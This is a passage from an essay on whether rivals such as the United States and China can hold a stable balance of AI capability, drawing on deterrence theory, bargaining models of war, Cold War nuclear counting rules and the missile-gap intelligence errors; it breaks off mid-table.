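# Whether rival powers can hold a stable balance of AI capability

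## What a stable balance requires

A balance of power is a distribution of strength among rival states in which none can easily impose its will on the rest. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union measured this balance by counting each other's missiles, bombers and warheads, and they came to believe that rough equality helped keep the peace. Artificial intelligence now raises the question of whether rivals, chiefly the United States and China, could hold a similar balance of AI capability, and what they would count to measure it.

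*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of such work object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy. Hatz accepts this difference but still thinks the comparison is worth making, partly because nuclear theory has precise terms for relations between rivals, including relations that turn out differently for AI.

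### Parity, stability and deterrence

Parity is rough equality between rivals on a measure both accept, such as the number of missiles each owns. A stable balance is a distribution of power that gives neither side a strong reason to attack or to race to overturn it. Deterrence means preventing an act by making the actor expect to lose more than it gains. Parity does not guarantee stability or deterrence, because both depend on incentives, which weapon counts alone do not determine.

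In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1958) criticized the journalist Richard Rovere for assuming that American bombs would reach their targets after a Russian attack. Rovere had written that such an attack would be folly even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads, with a missile for each, and the Americans had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter estimated that even if the bombers stood at ten separate sites, in shelters able to withstand anything short of a crater, the chance that any of them would survive was about one in a million.

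On this view, deterrence depends on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a first attack. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for any force meant to provide it. The force must operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. A count of bombers leaves out most of these requirements. Deterrence does not require parity, because a small force that can clear all six hurdles can deter a far larger one if it would do more damage than the attacker will accept.

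Parity does not bring stability either. *The strategy of conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) describes weapons too exposed to survive a first strike and retaliate. Their owner has a reason to fire early. The rival knows this and has a reason to fire even earlier, which makes two equal arsenals of such weapons extremely dangerous.

Schelling also showed that when rivals have equal forces, the temptation to attack shrinks as those forces grow. Suppose a country needs 100 missiles left after an attack to retaliate adequately, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If both sides own 200, the attacker must fire just over 200 to prevent adequate retaliation, which is almost exactly what it has. If both own 400, it needs more than 800, and if both own 800, it needs more than 2,400. This complicates the case for arms control treaties that set equal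 ceilings as low as possible. Schelling (1960) wanted arms control to make retaliatory forces more secure and reduce their need to strike quickly.

Stability without parity is easy to find among friends but harder to find among enemies. Canada does not match the United States in arms, but neither has a reason to attack the other. *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, a teaching table, measures instability between enemies. For each side, it subtracts the damage that side could do by striking second from the damage it could do by striking first, then multiplies the two differences. By this measure, the early American nuclear monopoly was stable, because the Soviet figures are zero and so is the product. The measure is right about the temptation to strike in haste, but it leaves out the incentive to enter an arms race, and the Soviet Union spent the monopoly years building a bomb.

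A balance can also be unstable even when deterrence works. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, quotes a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower about keeping a deterrent ready indefinitely. Eisenhower seems to have expected the deterrent to work, but he feared that its cost would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship.

Strategists have never agreed on one definition of stability, as *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* recounts, though most definitions rest on mutual vulnerability. Thomas Schelling wanted more than mutual restraint. During the 1961 Berlin crisis, he advised President Kennedy to plan for nuclear strikes meant to raise the level of risk and make the Soviet side back down. A government can favour a stable balance and still want to exploit an advantage, and nothing suggests that AI will change this.

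### When rivals disagree about who is stronger

War destroys things that both sides value, so two rivals who know roughly how a war would end ought to be able to settle on similar terms without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon took the central puzzle to be why they sometimes fight anyway. Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 100, each would lose 5 by fighting, whoever won, and both believe A would win with a probability of 60%. A expects 60 minus 5 from war, or 55, and B expects 40 minus 5, or 35. Any division that gives A between 55 and 65 is therefore better for both than war. The range is 10 wide because fighting would destroy 10 in total.

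If A still puts its chances of winning at 60% but B puts its own at 55%, A refuses anything below 55 and B refuses anything below 50, so no division of 100 satisfies both. Their estimates add up to 115%, and the extra 15 percentage points exceed the combined cost of war, which is 10. If B had put its chances at 45%, the excess would have been 5 points, and both sides would still have accepted some deals, though fewer than if their beliefs had agreed.

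The historian Geoffrey Blainey built a general account of war on this kind of disagreement in *The Causes of War* (1973), writing that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength" (quoted in Fearon). Kirkus Reviews (1973) noted that Blainey found a clear preponderance of power a better guarantee of peace than a balance. When one side is plainly stronger, both know it, but near parity a modest error is enough for each to believe that it leads. If Blainey is right, equality helps peace only when the rivals also have a shared estimate, meaning they roughly agree on their relative strength.

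Fearon argues that rivals cannot settle disagreements about their relative strength just by talking, because each side has private information and reasons to misrepresent it. A state may exaggerate its strength to get better terms, or hide it to protect a surprise. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff estimated an even chance of winning if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. It could not use that knowledge to win concessions, because Russia had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining the war plan convincingly would have ruined it.

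Blainey's account needs amending, because rivals can agree about their relative strength and still fight if one is unsure how much the other would suffer to get its way. Slantchev (2005), in *Causes of War*, gives an example. A and B dispute territory worth $10 billion, and both know that A would have a 65% chance of winning a war, which would cost it $2 billion. A thinks there is a 30% chance that war would cost B only $1 billion, in which case B will fight unless it gets $2.5 billion. Otherwise war would cost B $4 billion, and B will give way. If A concedes $2.5 billion, it keeps $7.5 billion for certain. If it demands everything, it can expect $8.35 billion on average, even with a 30% risk of war, so the gamble is rational. B cannot change A's mind by saying that war would cost it only $1 billion, because it would say the same if the true figure were $4 billion.

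Analysts with the same facts may also judge a new technology differently. Fearon classes such disagreement as a limit on rationality, but suspects it may explain more misjudgements of strength than secrecy does. He knew of no clear case in which leaders who met a firm opponent in a crisis then lowered their estimate of their own chances of winning. For AI, this kind of disagreement seems at least as serious a worry as secrecy. Two governments could read the same test scores and disagree about how much the tested abilities would help in a war.

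### When the odds are about to change

Better measurement would help with disagreement about relative strength, but rivals can still go to war when they agree on who is stronger now and who will be stronger later. A side that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its later strength, and better measurement does not solve this commitment problem.

Suppose the rivals will divide the same prize of 100 next year, and war would again reduce each side's payoff by 5. A has a 60% chance of winning a war today, so it expects 55 from fighting now. If A's chance will fall to 40% by next year, B's will be 60%, and B will accept nothing below 55. A can then get at most 45 by waiting, so it does better to attack now, although both sides would prefer a settlement that gave A, say, 58. B may sincerely promise such a settlement today, but next year it will have no reason to honour the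 promise, and no court can force it to.

If A's chance of winning will fall only to 52%, B can expect 43 from fighting next year, so A could get as much as 57 by waiting. That is more than the 55 A can expect from fighting now, so peace is possible. It is not assured, because A can expect only 47 from fighting next year, and B may offer little more than that.

| | Chance falls to 40% | Chance falls to 52% |
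|---|---|---|
| A expects from fighting now | 55 | 55 |
| Least B will accept next year | 55 | 43 |
| Most A can get by waiting | 45 | 57 |
| Fall in A's odds, in points | 20 | 8 |

If A's odds would fall by 10 points, to 50%, it is indifferent between fighting now and waiting. So A is tempted to fight a preventive war when the shift in odds exceeds the two sides' combined losses from fighting, with both measured as shares of the prize. Powell derives a more general condition for rivals who bargain over many periods. They fight when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side has received what it could secure by force. In the example, the surplus is the 10 saved by avoiding war.

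B can sometimes pay A now for the losses to come, but not always. In Slantchev's example, a territory yields $10 billion today and another $10 billion in ten years, war costs each side $1 billion, and A's odds of winning fall from 75% now to 25% by then. A expects $14 billion from an immediate war. The most B can offer today is the full $10 billion, and A can hope for at most $3.5 billion later. That totals $13.5 billion, which is less than A expects from fighting now.

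An advantage from striking first creates the same problem. Suppose that A wins 66% of the time if it attacks first and 54% if B does, and that war again costs each side 5. To stay at peace, A needs at least 61 and B at least 41. That totals 102, but the prize is worth only 100. Powell treats this as a shift in power too, because a state that chooses to talk gives its rival the chance to strike first.

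Fearon adds that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown, even if it doesn't expect an attack. German leaders in 1914 watched Russian military power rise and expected a stronger Russia to press harder in the Balkans, whatever it promised. Fearon thinks this fear made them more willing to risk war, but he does not think it was the only cause. He also notes that the rising state can ease the problem by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. European powers sometimes did this with territory and called it compensation.

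The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to AI and rates the commitment problem as the greater danger. This is plausible because a perfect public measure of AI capability would remove much of the guesswork but would also let the trailing state see exactly how fast its position was getting worse.

### Making a frontier model

The AI capability that rivals would have to measure is the product of an industrial process. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Its developer begins with thousands of specialised chips linked in data centres. These supply compute, or computing power for AI, which analysts measure as either a stock of chips or the number of operations performed. In pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of text across a huge body of writing, and software adjusts billions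 of internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. The result is a file of weights that anyone who holds it can copy. Deployment means running copies on chips for customers, a government or the developer's own staff, and a developer may use a model privately for months before releasing it. Better methods get more capability from the same compute, and if models speed up the search for better methods, a lead may widen by itself.

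### Five questions to put to a balance

The two routes to war suggest what to ask of anything that rivals might try to balance, whether warheads, chips or test scores:

1. Can anyone count it?
2. Can the rival see it?
3. Does the count track usable power?
4. How fast does it change?
5. How large an error can the balance absorb?

Counting requires a unit that both sides accept. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, which trained experts can check against objective standards. AI has no equivalent measurement for establishing what a model might do. Chips are physical objects, but for a government worried about its rival's models, they are only indirect evidence of what those models might do.

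Letting rivals see each other's forces also carries risks. Hurricane winds once disabled a very large part of the American B-36 bomber fleet, then the country's main means of retaliation. Schelling thought it much better for neither side to know exactly when the other was in such a state. Inspections that locate every weapon also provide a list of targets, and the same could be true of inspections that locate data centres. Rivals are also rarely equally good at secrecy. Wohlstetter believed that a totalitarian state could hide its forces far better than a democracy, and warned that the defender's ignorance of the attacker's missiles would not deter the attacker.

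Rovere's ten bombers show that a count can be a poor measure of usable power. Similarly, an AI model might have excellent scores but no army or agency able to use it.

Speed matters because the commitment problem depends on how far the odds move before the rivals can strike a new bargain. Nuclear weapons developed over decades, but Fujimoto and Benz note that AI may advance while diplomats are still negotiating.

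The margin for error depends on the combined costs of war relative to the value of the prize. If the prize is worth 100 and the costs total 10, the rivals can still avoid war despite 10 percentage points of overlapping optimism about winning, or a 10-point shift in the odds. If the prize becomes ten times as valuable and the costs stay the same, the margin falls to one point. Secure second-strike forces widen the margin by raising the costs of war. If those costs exceed the value of the whole prize, a deal exists even when each side is certain of victory, and miscounting missiles hardly matters. An AI lead could narrow the margin in two ways. It might promise a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals, which would be an enormous prize. If it also threatened the weaker side's ability to retaliate, it would lower the costs of war.

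## How the United States and the Soviet Union counted nuclear forces

Nuclear weapons are the standard example of a capability that rivals can count, yet the United States and the Soviet Union argued for two decades about what to count. Each could strike the other's homeland with intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) on land, ballistic missiles on submarines, and heavy bombers. These differed in speed, accuracy and payload, so equality between the two arsenals depended on counting rules, the agreed conventions for turning a varied arsenal into a number. Both governments had to accept a rule and be able to check it, but the rule did not have to be accurate, and some rules gave totals that the negotiators knew were wrong.

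### Launchers

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced the first two agreements in May 1972. *SALT Treaties* explains that one, a treaty, restricted each side's missile defences to two sites with 100 launchers at each. The other, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of offensive missile launchers, meaning silos on land and tubes on submarines. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the United States kept 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union 1,618. The United States could go from 656 submarine tubes to 710, and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950, but only by dismantling an older launcher for each new tube. The totals therefore stayed at 1,710 for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union, which had 38% more.

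The Nixon administration accepted the gap in launchers because the agreement left out heavy bombers and warheads. The United States had several times as many heavy bombers as the Soviet Union and more than twice as many warheads. The United States also had no plans to build more launchers in the next few years, while the Soviet Union was adding them quickly. The freeze was to last five years, and the U.S. State Department (1972) presented it to the president as limited in scope and time.

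Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat, thought the Interim Agreement's unequal totals set a bad precedent. Congress approved the agreement with a Jackson amendment that asked the president to seek a later treaty that would not hold American forces to lower levels than Soviet ones. Equal totals had become a political requirement, largely separate from any military argument for them, and no president could easily bring the Senate another agreement with a lower American total, however large the American lead in bombers.

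In November 1974, President Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok to equal limits on their nuclear forces. Each side could have up to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers in any mix, but no more than 1,320 of these could be launchers for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Including bombers in the count made equal totals possible, and the lower limit was added because missiles could now carry several warheads.

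### Multiple warheads

A count of launchers is a fair guide to striking power if each launcher holds one missile and each missile carries one warhead. In 1970, the United States began to deploy the Minuteman III, an ICBM that could send three warheads to three separate targets. The Poseidon submarine missile followed and usually carried about ten. The United States had 1,710 missile launchers throughout the 1970s, while the number of its strategic warheads more than doubled. The Soviet Union then put multiple warheads on larger missiles that could carry more of them.

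Schelling's missile duel shows how this affected stability. With 200 single-warhead missiles on each side and an even chance that each shot succeeds, the attacker had to fire nearly everything it had. If each missile instead carries ten warheads, the attacker can aim five at each silo, leaving about six of the 200 missiles, with roughly 60 warheads between them. That is too few if retaliation requires 100. The attack uses 1,000 warheads, which fit on 100 missiles, so the attacker still has half its force. The two sides are equal before the attack in both versions, but the advantage of firing first is much greater with ten warheads per missile. This calculation no longer holds when submarines at sea are included, because the attacker cannot aim at them, and both countries had many.

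Multiple warheads were also hard to see, because a satellite can photograph a silo but not the inside of a missile's nose. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975), from a year after Vladivostok, has a separate protocol just for verifying the limit on multiple-warhead missiles. The negotiators agreed that if a country had ever flight-tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type would count as having them. Silos posed a similar problem. At Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, in Ukraine, 180 Soviet silos looked much alike from above. About 60 held a new multiple-warhead missile and the rest an older type, but Soviet negotiators eventually agreed to count all 180 as multiple-warhead launchers.

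President Carter and Brezhnev signed the resulting treaty, SALT II, in June 1979. It kept the ceiling of 2,400, which was to fall to 2,250, and placed three more ceilings inside it:

- 1,320 for launchers of multiple-warhead missiles together with bombers carrying long-range cruise missiles
- 1,200 for launchers of multiple-warhead missiles alone
- 820 for launchers of multiple-warhead ICBMs

The limits tightened as the weapons became better suited to a first strike. SALT II also capped the number of warheads on each type of missile, since a limit on launchers would do little to limit warheads if a large missile could carry twenty or thirty. Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and it never entered into force. Both countries broadly kept to its limits until the United States deliberately exceeded them in 1986.

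### Attributed warheads

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or START I, followed in July 1991 and capped the total number of warheads. Its text, in the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*, gave each side seven years to get down to 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers and 6,000 warheads. No more than 4,900 of the warheads could be on ballistic missiles. Of those 4,900, no more than 1,540 could be on heavy ICBMs, which in practice meant the Soviet SS-18, and no more than 1,100 on mobile ICBMs.

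The treaty limited attributed warheads, because no one was going to open every missile and count the real ones. The two governments agreed on a number for each existing type of missile, and every missile of that type counted as carrying that number, whatever it actually carried. For a new type, the number was the most warheads its owner had ever flight-tested on it. Near the end of a missile's flight, a small platform turns to a new aim point for each warhead and releases it. A country could rehearse these releases in a flight test without releasing anything, so the negotiators closed the loophole by counting each rehearsal as a warhead.

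They also worried about missiles that could carry more warheads than their owner chose to test them with. Throw-weight is the payload a missile can deliver, including the warheads, the platform that releases them and any decoys. Suppose a country builds a new type with a throw-weight of 4,000 kilograms, uses an existing design for its front section, and tests it with three warheads of 300 kilograms each. Under the treaty, 40% of the throw-weight, or 1,600 kilograms, is divided by the weight of the lightest warhead tested, which gives 5.3. Each missile therefore counts as at least five warheads, even though it was tested with only three.

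Under other rules, a new silo began to count once workers had poured its concrete or twelve months after they started digging, whichever came first. An operational launcher counted as holding a missile even if it was empty. A country could lower the number of warheads attributed to some existing missile types. If it took more than two warheads off a missile, however, it had to destroy the platform that held them and install a smaller one, which made it slower to put the warheads back.

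Bombers generally counted as fewer warheads than they could carry. An American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles could carry up to 20 but counted as 10 warheads, and its Soviet counterpart could carry up to 16 but counted as eight. These lower counts applied to the first 150 such bombers on the American side and the first 180 on the Soviet side, and any beyond that counted at their full load. A bomber with only gravity bombs or short-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many it held. The usual justification was that bombers are poor weapons for a surprise attack, because they take hours to arrive, can turn back, and have to get past air defences that no treaty limited. The lower counts also suited the United States, which had more bombers.

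A short treaty of 2002 set a range of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads but had no counting rules or inspections of its own. New START, the next treaty with detailed limits, changed the rules again. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) lists its three ceilings: 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not. The treaty counted the actual number of warheads on missiles, but it counted each bomber as one warhead, whatever it could carry. By then neither country kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day, so a count of the weapons on board would usually have been zero.

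A bomber able to carry 20 cruise missiles counted as 10 warheads under START I and as one under New START. A fleet of 60 could deliver 1,200 warheads but counted as 600 under the first treaty and 60 under the second. If the force also included 400 missiles of a type listed at three warheads, each actually carrying one, it would count as 1,800 under START I and 460 under New START, with no weapons removed. Part of the apparent fall from 6,000 to 1,550 warheads therefore came from the change in counting rules. The New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* criticized the treaty because the United States could comply and still deploy 1,922 warheads, even with only one on each missile. The arithmetic is right, but the excess matters less for stability because the uncounted weapons were the slower ones carried by bombers.

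### How the leader changed with the measure

START I obliged both governments to declare what they had. The figures for September 1990, counted under the treaty's own rules, produce different leaders:

| Measure | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | 2,246 | 2,500 |
| Attributed warheads | 10,563 | 10,271 |
| Attributed warheads on ballistic missiles only | 8,210 | 9,416 |
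| Missile throw-weight (metric tons) | 2,361 | 6,626 |

The United States was slightly ahead in total warheads because of its bombers, even with the discount. The Soviet Union had nearly three times as much throw-weight because its missiles were bigger. American critics of arms control tended to cite throw-weight, partly because it indicated how many warheads a country could add later. The treaty's throw-weight cap of 3,600 metric tons required the Soviet Union to give up almost half its total but didn't require any cuts by the United States.

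The gaps had been wider in the late 1970s. The United States then had almost twice as many warheads, while the Soviet Union led in launchers, throw-weight and megatonnage, the total explosive yield of the arsenal. The United States fell behind in megatonnage partly by choice. Its total peaked around 1960, then dropped as it replaced very large bombs with smaller, more accurate weapons.

Accuracy mattered because of a fifth measure, hard-target kill, the ability to destroy something built to withstand blast, such as a missile silo. Let R be the distance within which an explosion would destroy the silo, and let C be the distance from the aim point within which half of all warheads land. The chance that one warhead destroys the silo is 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²). If R and C are equal, the chance is 50%, as in Schelling's example. Halving C raises the chance to 94%. R grows only with the cube root of the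 yield, so matching that improvement with a bigger explosion takes eight times the yield. The United States led in accuracy for most of the 1970s. Around 1980, improved guidance on large Soviet ICBMs gave the Soviet Union the advantage against silos, but the United States regained it with new missiles later in the decade.

No single measure was best for every purpose. Launchers were the easiest to see. Hard-target kill came closest to capturing the temptation to strike first, but it was the hardest for a rival to check, because estimating a missile's accuracy, C, requires knowledge of the guidance equipment inside it and of test results that its owner keeps secret. The treaties limited hard-target kill only indirectly, by restricting heavy missiles and multiple warheads.

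### What made the count possible

Strategic weapons are large, few and slow to build. A silo takes months to dig, and a missile submarine spends years in a shipyard that satellites can photograph. American officials had badly misjudged the number of Soviet missiles before they had good satellite pictures, but by 1972 they could count silos without Moscow's help. SALT I relied on satellites and had no inspectors. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) notes.

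The Soviet military was so secretive that, by American accounts, one of its generals at the SALT I talks asked the American delegates not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of his civilian colleagues. The negotiators worked from American figures until the Soviet delegation handed over official numbers during SALT II. The delegation's leader joked that this had undone four hundred years of Russian history.

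By the time of START I, the two sides were exchanging a full database, along with notices of movements, flight tests and eliminations. Special communication centres carried the notices, and the receiving side had to acknowledge each one within an hour. Inspectors could visit bases to check the declarations. Some checks needed instruments. A 1987 treaty had banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors used neutron detectors to tell the two apart by their warheads, as Fujimoto and Benz describe.

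The two governments also agreed to build and base their weapons in ways that made them easier to count. START I banned underground facilities that missile submarines could enter. It also required bombers with long-range cruise missiles to look different from other bombers of the same type. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the negotiators set out detailed provisions in a separate letter to show that the American B-1 bomber was not equipped for such missiles. These measures required cooperation beyond satellite monitoring, and they somewhat limited how both militaries could run their forces.

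Mobile missiles were the hardest case because their mobility, which helps them survive an attack, also makes them difficult to count. For this reason, the United States wanted SALT I to ban mobile ICBMs on land. When the Soviet Union would not agree, the United States declared that it would consider their deployment inconsistent with the agreement's objectives (The Aerospace Corporation, 2021). START I allowed them but kept them in peacetime to areas of no more than five square kilometres, each with no more than ten road-mobile launchers. Crews could take the launchers out for routine movements and scatter them much more widely in a crisis. A rival could therefore count the missiles on an ordinary day without being sure of finding them in a war, which addresses much of the worry that inspections give an attacker a list of targets. The solution depended on the missiles being physical objects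 that could stay in one place for counting and leave quickly in an emergency.

### Whether parity mattered

Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated SALT I for Nixon, asked reporters in 1974 what strategic superiority was and what anyone could do with it when both sides had so many weapons. He later disowned the remark, but his question sums up the main dispute about counting nuclear forces.

Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate SALT I and resigned from the American delegation in 1974, took the other side and became the best-known opponent of SALT II. In the 1950s he had compared nuclear weapons to the queens in a game of chess. They might never take a piece, but their position would still decide which side could safely advance a bishop or a pawn. In *Assuring Strategic Stability in an Era of Détente* (1976), he calculated that by 1977 the Soviet Union could attack American nuclear forces, absorb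 an American strike on its own forces, and still have more throw-weight left. An American president would then have little to fire except submarine missiles, which were too inaccurate to destroy silos. If he fired them at cities, the Soviet Union would destroy American cities in return. Nitze thought Soviet leaders were unlikely to try this, but he expected the United States to give way earlier, in some smaller crisis, because both sides would know how such an exchange would end.

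The political scientist Robert Jervis replied to this line of thought in *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter* (1979). He argued that once each country has a secure second strike, neither can protect its cities, even with a lead in warheads or throw-weight. Each side's stake in the outcome and willingness to take risks then decide a crisis. Ratios could still matter if leaders believe they do, but Jervis thought such beliefs were open to change. He also thought that American officials who kept announcing that their country was falling behind were helping to create the weakness they feared.

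Crises provide little evidence on whether nuclear superiority helps a state prevail. The United States had a huge nuclear lead during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the Soviet Union backed down. Nitze, who advised President Kennedy at the time, gave much of the credit to nuclear superiority. In 1982, six other participants, including former defence secretary Robert McNamara, wrote that it had not been a critical factor and credited American conventional strength in the Caribbean. Statistical studies also disagree. Matthew Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, studied 52 pairs of nuclear-armed opponents in crises and found that the side with more warheads won more often. In the same year, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, examined more than 200 coercive threats and found that those made by nuclear-armed states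 were no more successful than those made by other states. Kroenig's finding is limited evidence because his pairs come from only about 20 crises, several of them between the same two superpowers.

Jervis has the stronger argument about what a war would have done, but archival evidence suggests that American leaders in the 1970s did not act as if he was right, which helps Nitze's case. Brendan Rittenhouse Green's *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) uses declassified records to argue that they never became content with parity and doubted that mutual vulnerability was as permanent as the theory held. On this reading, SALT I was partly a means of competing. Congress was reluctant to pay for larger forces, and the Soviet Union was good at building missiles in quantity, so Washington gave up little by agreeing to cap launchers. The cap moved the competition towards accuracy, guidance and submarine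 tracking, where American industry was stronger.

Green's records are much better evidence of what American officials wanted than of what they would have gained, because no crisis tested the advantage. They still show a problem with any agreed measure, which is that two rivals can accept a count, verify it and keep to it while each looks for an advantage in whatever it leaves out. If that advantage depends on secrecy, as submarine tracking did, its owner cannot show it to the rival, and the shared estimate that the treaty was supposed to support becomes less accurate. Deterrence held anyway, probably because both arsenals were so large that neither government could be confident of disarming the other, even if the count was wrong by thousands of warheads.

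### The end of New START

Verification under New START broke down before the treaty's limits did. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces the following month (Isachenkov 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). CISAC's *Responding to Putin's Proposal to Extend New START* explains that the limit of 1,550 warheads is harder to monitor without inspections and notifications. In January 2025, the American government judged that Russia may have exceeded the limit during the previous year, but it could no longer be certain.

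New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to keep to its central limits for another year if the United States did the same. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Washington never formally answered. President Trump said he wanted a new and better treaty. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the two largest arsenals had no caps for the first time in more than half a century. A week later, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the old limits for as long as the United States did. That is a form of parity, but no inspectors verify it, and either side can end it with an announcement. Both countries have spare warheads in storage and missiles with room for them. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, warned the Senate that Russia could load its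 missiles faster if the United States began to expand.

American officials also object that New START left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has many more than the United States, along with its new kinds of long-range weapons and the growing Chinese arsenal. They want a successor to cover all three. A third country makes parity harder to define. If each of the three insisted on matching the other two combined, they could all be satisfied only if none had any weapons. China has consistently refused three-way reduction talks because it considers its arsenal much too small for them, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports.

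On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limits in their joint statement. That morning, Trump had told Fox News that a country needs only about ten nuclear weapons, the same figure Rovere gave, but that he would find it hard to make deep cuts to the American arsenal. He said Chinese officials had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000. The next day, the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said he saw no grounds for saying that formal talks would begin, either between Russia and the United States or among all three countries. He added, in remarks reported in Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026), that new kinds of weapons had made it rash to treat stability as a question of nuclear arms alone.

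## The missile gap: deterrence with a false estimate of the other side

Between 1957 and 1961, American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of ICBMs within a few years, far more than the United States. In mid-1961, the Soviet Union had four launchers. This error, known as the missile gap, tests Blainey's claim that peace depends on rivals agreeing about their relative strength, because deterrence had to work for four years while one side badly misjudged the other.

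### Where the number 500 came from

The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test in August 1957 and used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik in October. American analysts tracked the tests by radar and soon knew a fair amount about the missile, but they had almost no information about how many the Soviet Union was building. In a joint estimate that December, CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), the intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could field its first 10 missiles by mid-1959 at the latest, 100 about a year later, and 500 two or three years after the first 10.

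The journalist Fred Kaplan traces the figure of 500 to an earlier mistake about bombers, in a chapter of *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection edited by Bird and Bird. In July 1955, American attachés counted 28 new Bison bombers at a Moscow air show. Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed and that Soviet leaders wanted about 500, the number American planners thought an attack on the United States would need. CIA economists then studied the tail numbers and concluded that the factory was making Bisons in batches of five, not ten. The bomber forecasts collapsed around the time of Sputnik, and by Kaplan's account the Air Force then applied the same figure of 500 to missiles.

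The next estimate, *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (August 1958), repeated the figure. According to a footnote in the text published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the analysts had picked 100 and 500 arbitrarily, to give some measure of what Soviet industry could do. The public did not see this caveat at the time. In 1959, the defence secretary testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States.

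The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake. In February 1959, he announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and by June a CIA paper was treating this as fact. Khrushchev had good reason to exaggerate, so on Fearon's argument nobody should have believed him, but the Soviet Union really had launched Sputnik, which made his claim plausible.

By August 1958, the CIA had detected only six Soviet ICBM launches. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made the American Atlas missile, told the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, that the true number had to be much higher, because an ICBM needed at least 20 tests before it was ready for use. Lanphier was right that six tests did not fit a forecast of hundreds of missiles, but the count was correct and the forecast was too high.

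### Agencies with different answers

In February 1960, the agencies began basing their forecasts on what they thought Soviet leaders intended instead of what Soviet industry could do, and cut the forecast for mid-1961 to between 140 and 200 launchers. By August, they could no longer agree, and the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* gives three forecasts for mid-1963: 400 launchers from the CIA's director, 700 from the Air Force, and 200 from the Army and Navy. None of the agencies had identified an operational launch site outside the Soviet test range.

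The forecasts matched the agencies' interests. A large Soviet missile force was the Air Force's best argument for building a large American one, while the Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money. Intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and ICBMs, insisted that the Soviet Union was hiding missiles in barns and medieval monasteries. Budgets cannot fully explain the overestimates, because the CIA also overestimated the Soviet force and had no missiles to buy. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but estimated Soviet ICBMs more accurately because they began with different assumptions.

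A 1968 CIA review, in CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), attributes the false estimate to poor evidence and the way analysts treated it. They decided that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean there was no deployment. This was reasonable in 1958, when they had seen little of the Soviet Union, but became less so each year that no such evidence appeared. The Army's intelligence chief made this objection in 1960. According to the review, the analysts would have preferred to give no numbers, but the threat seemed too important and defence planners needed figures.

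| Estimate issued | Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1961 | In mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
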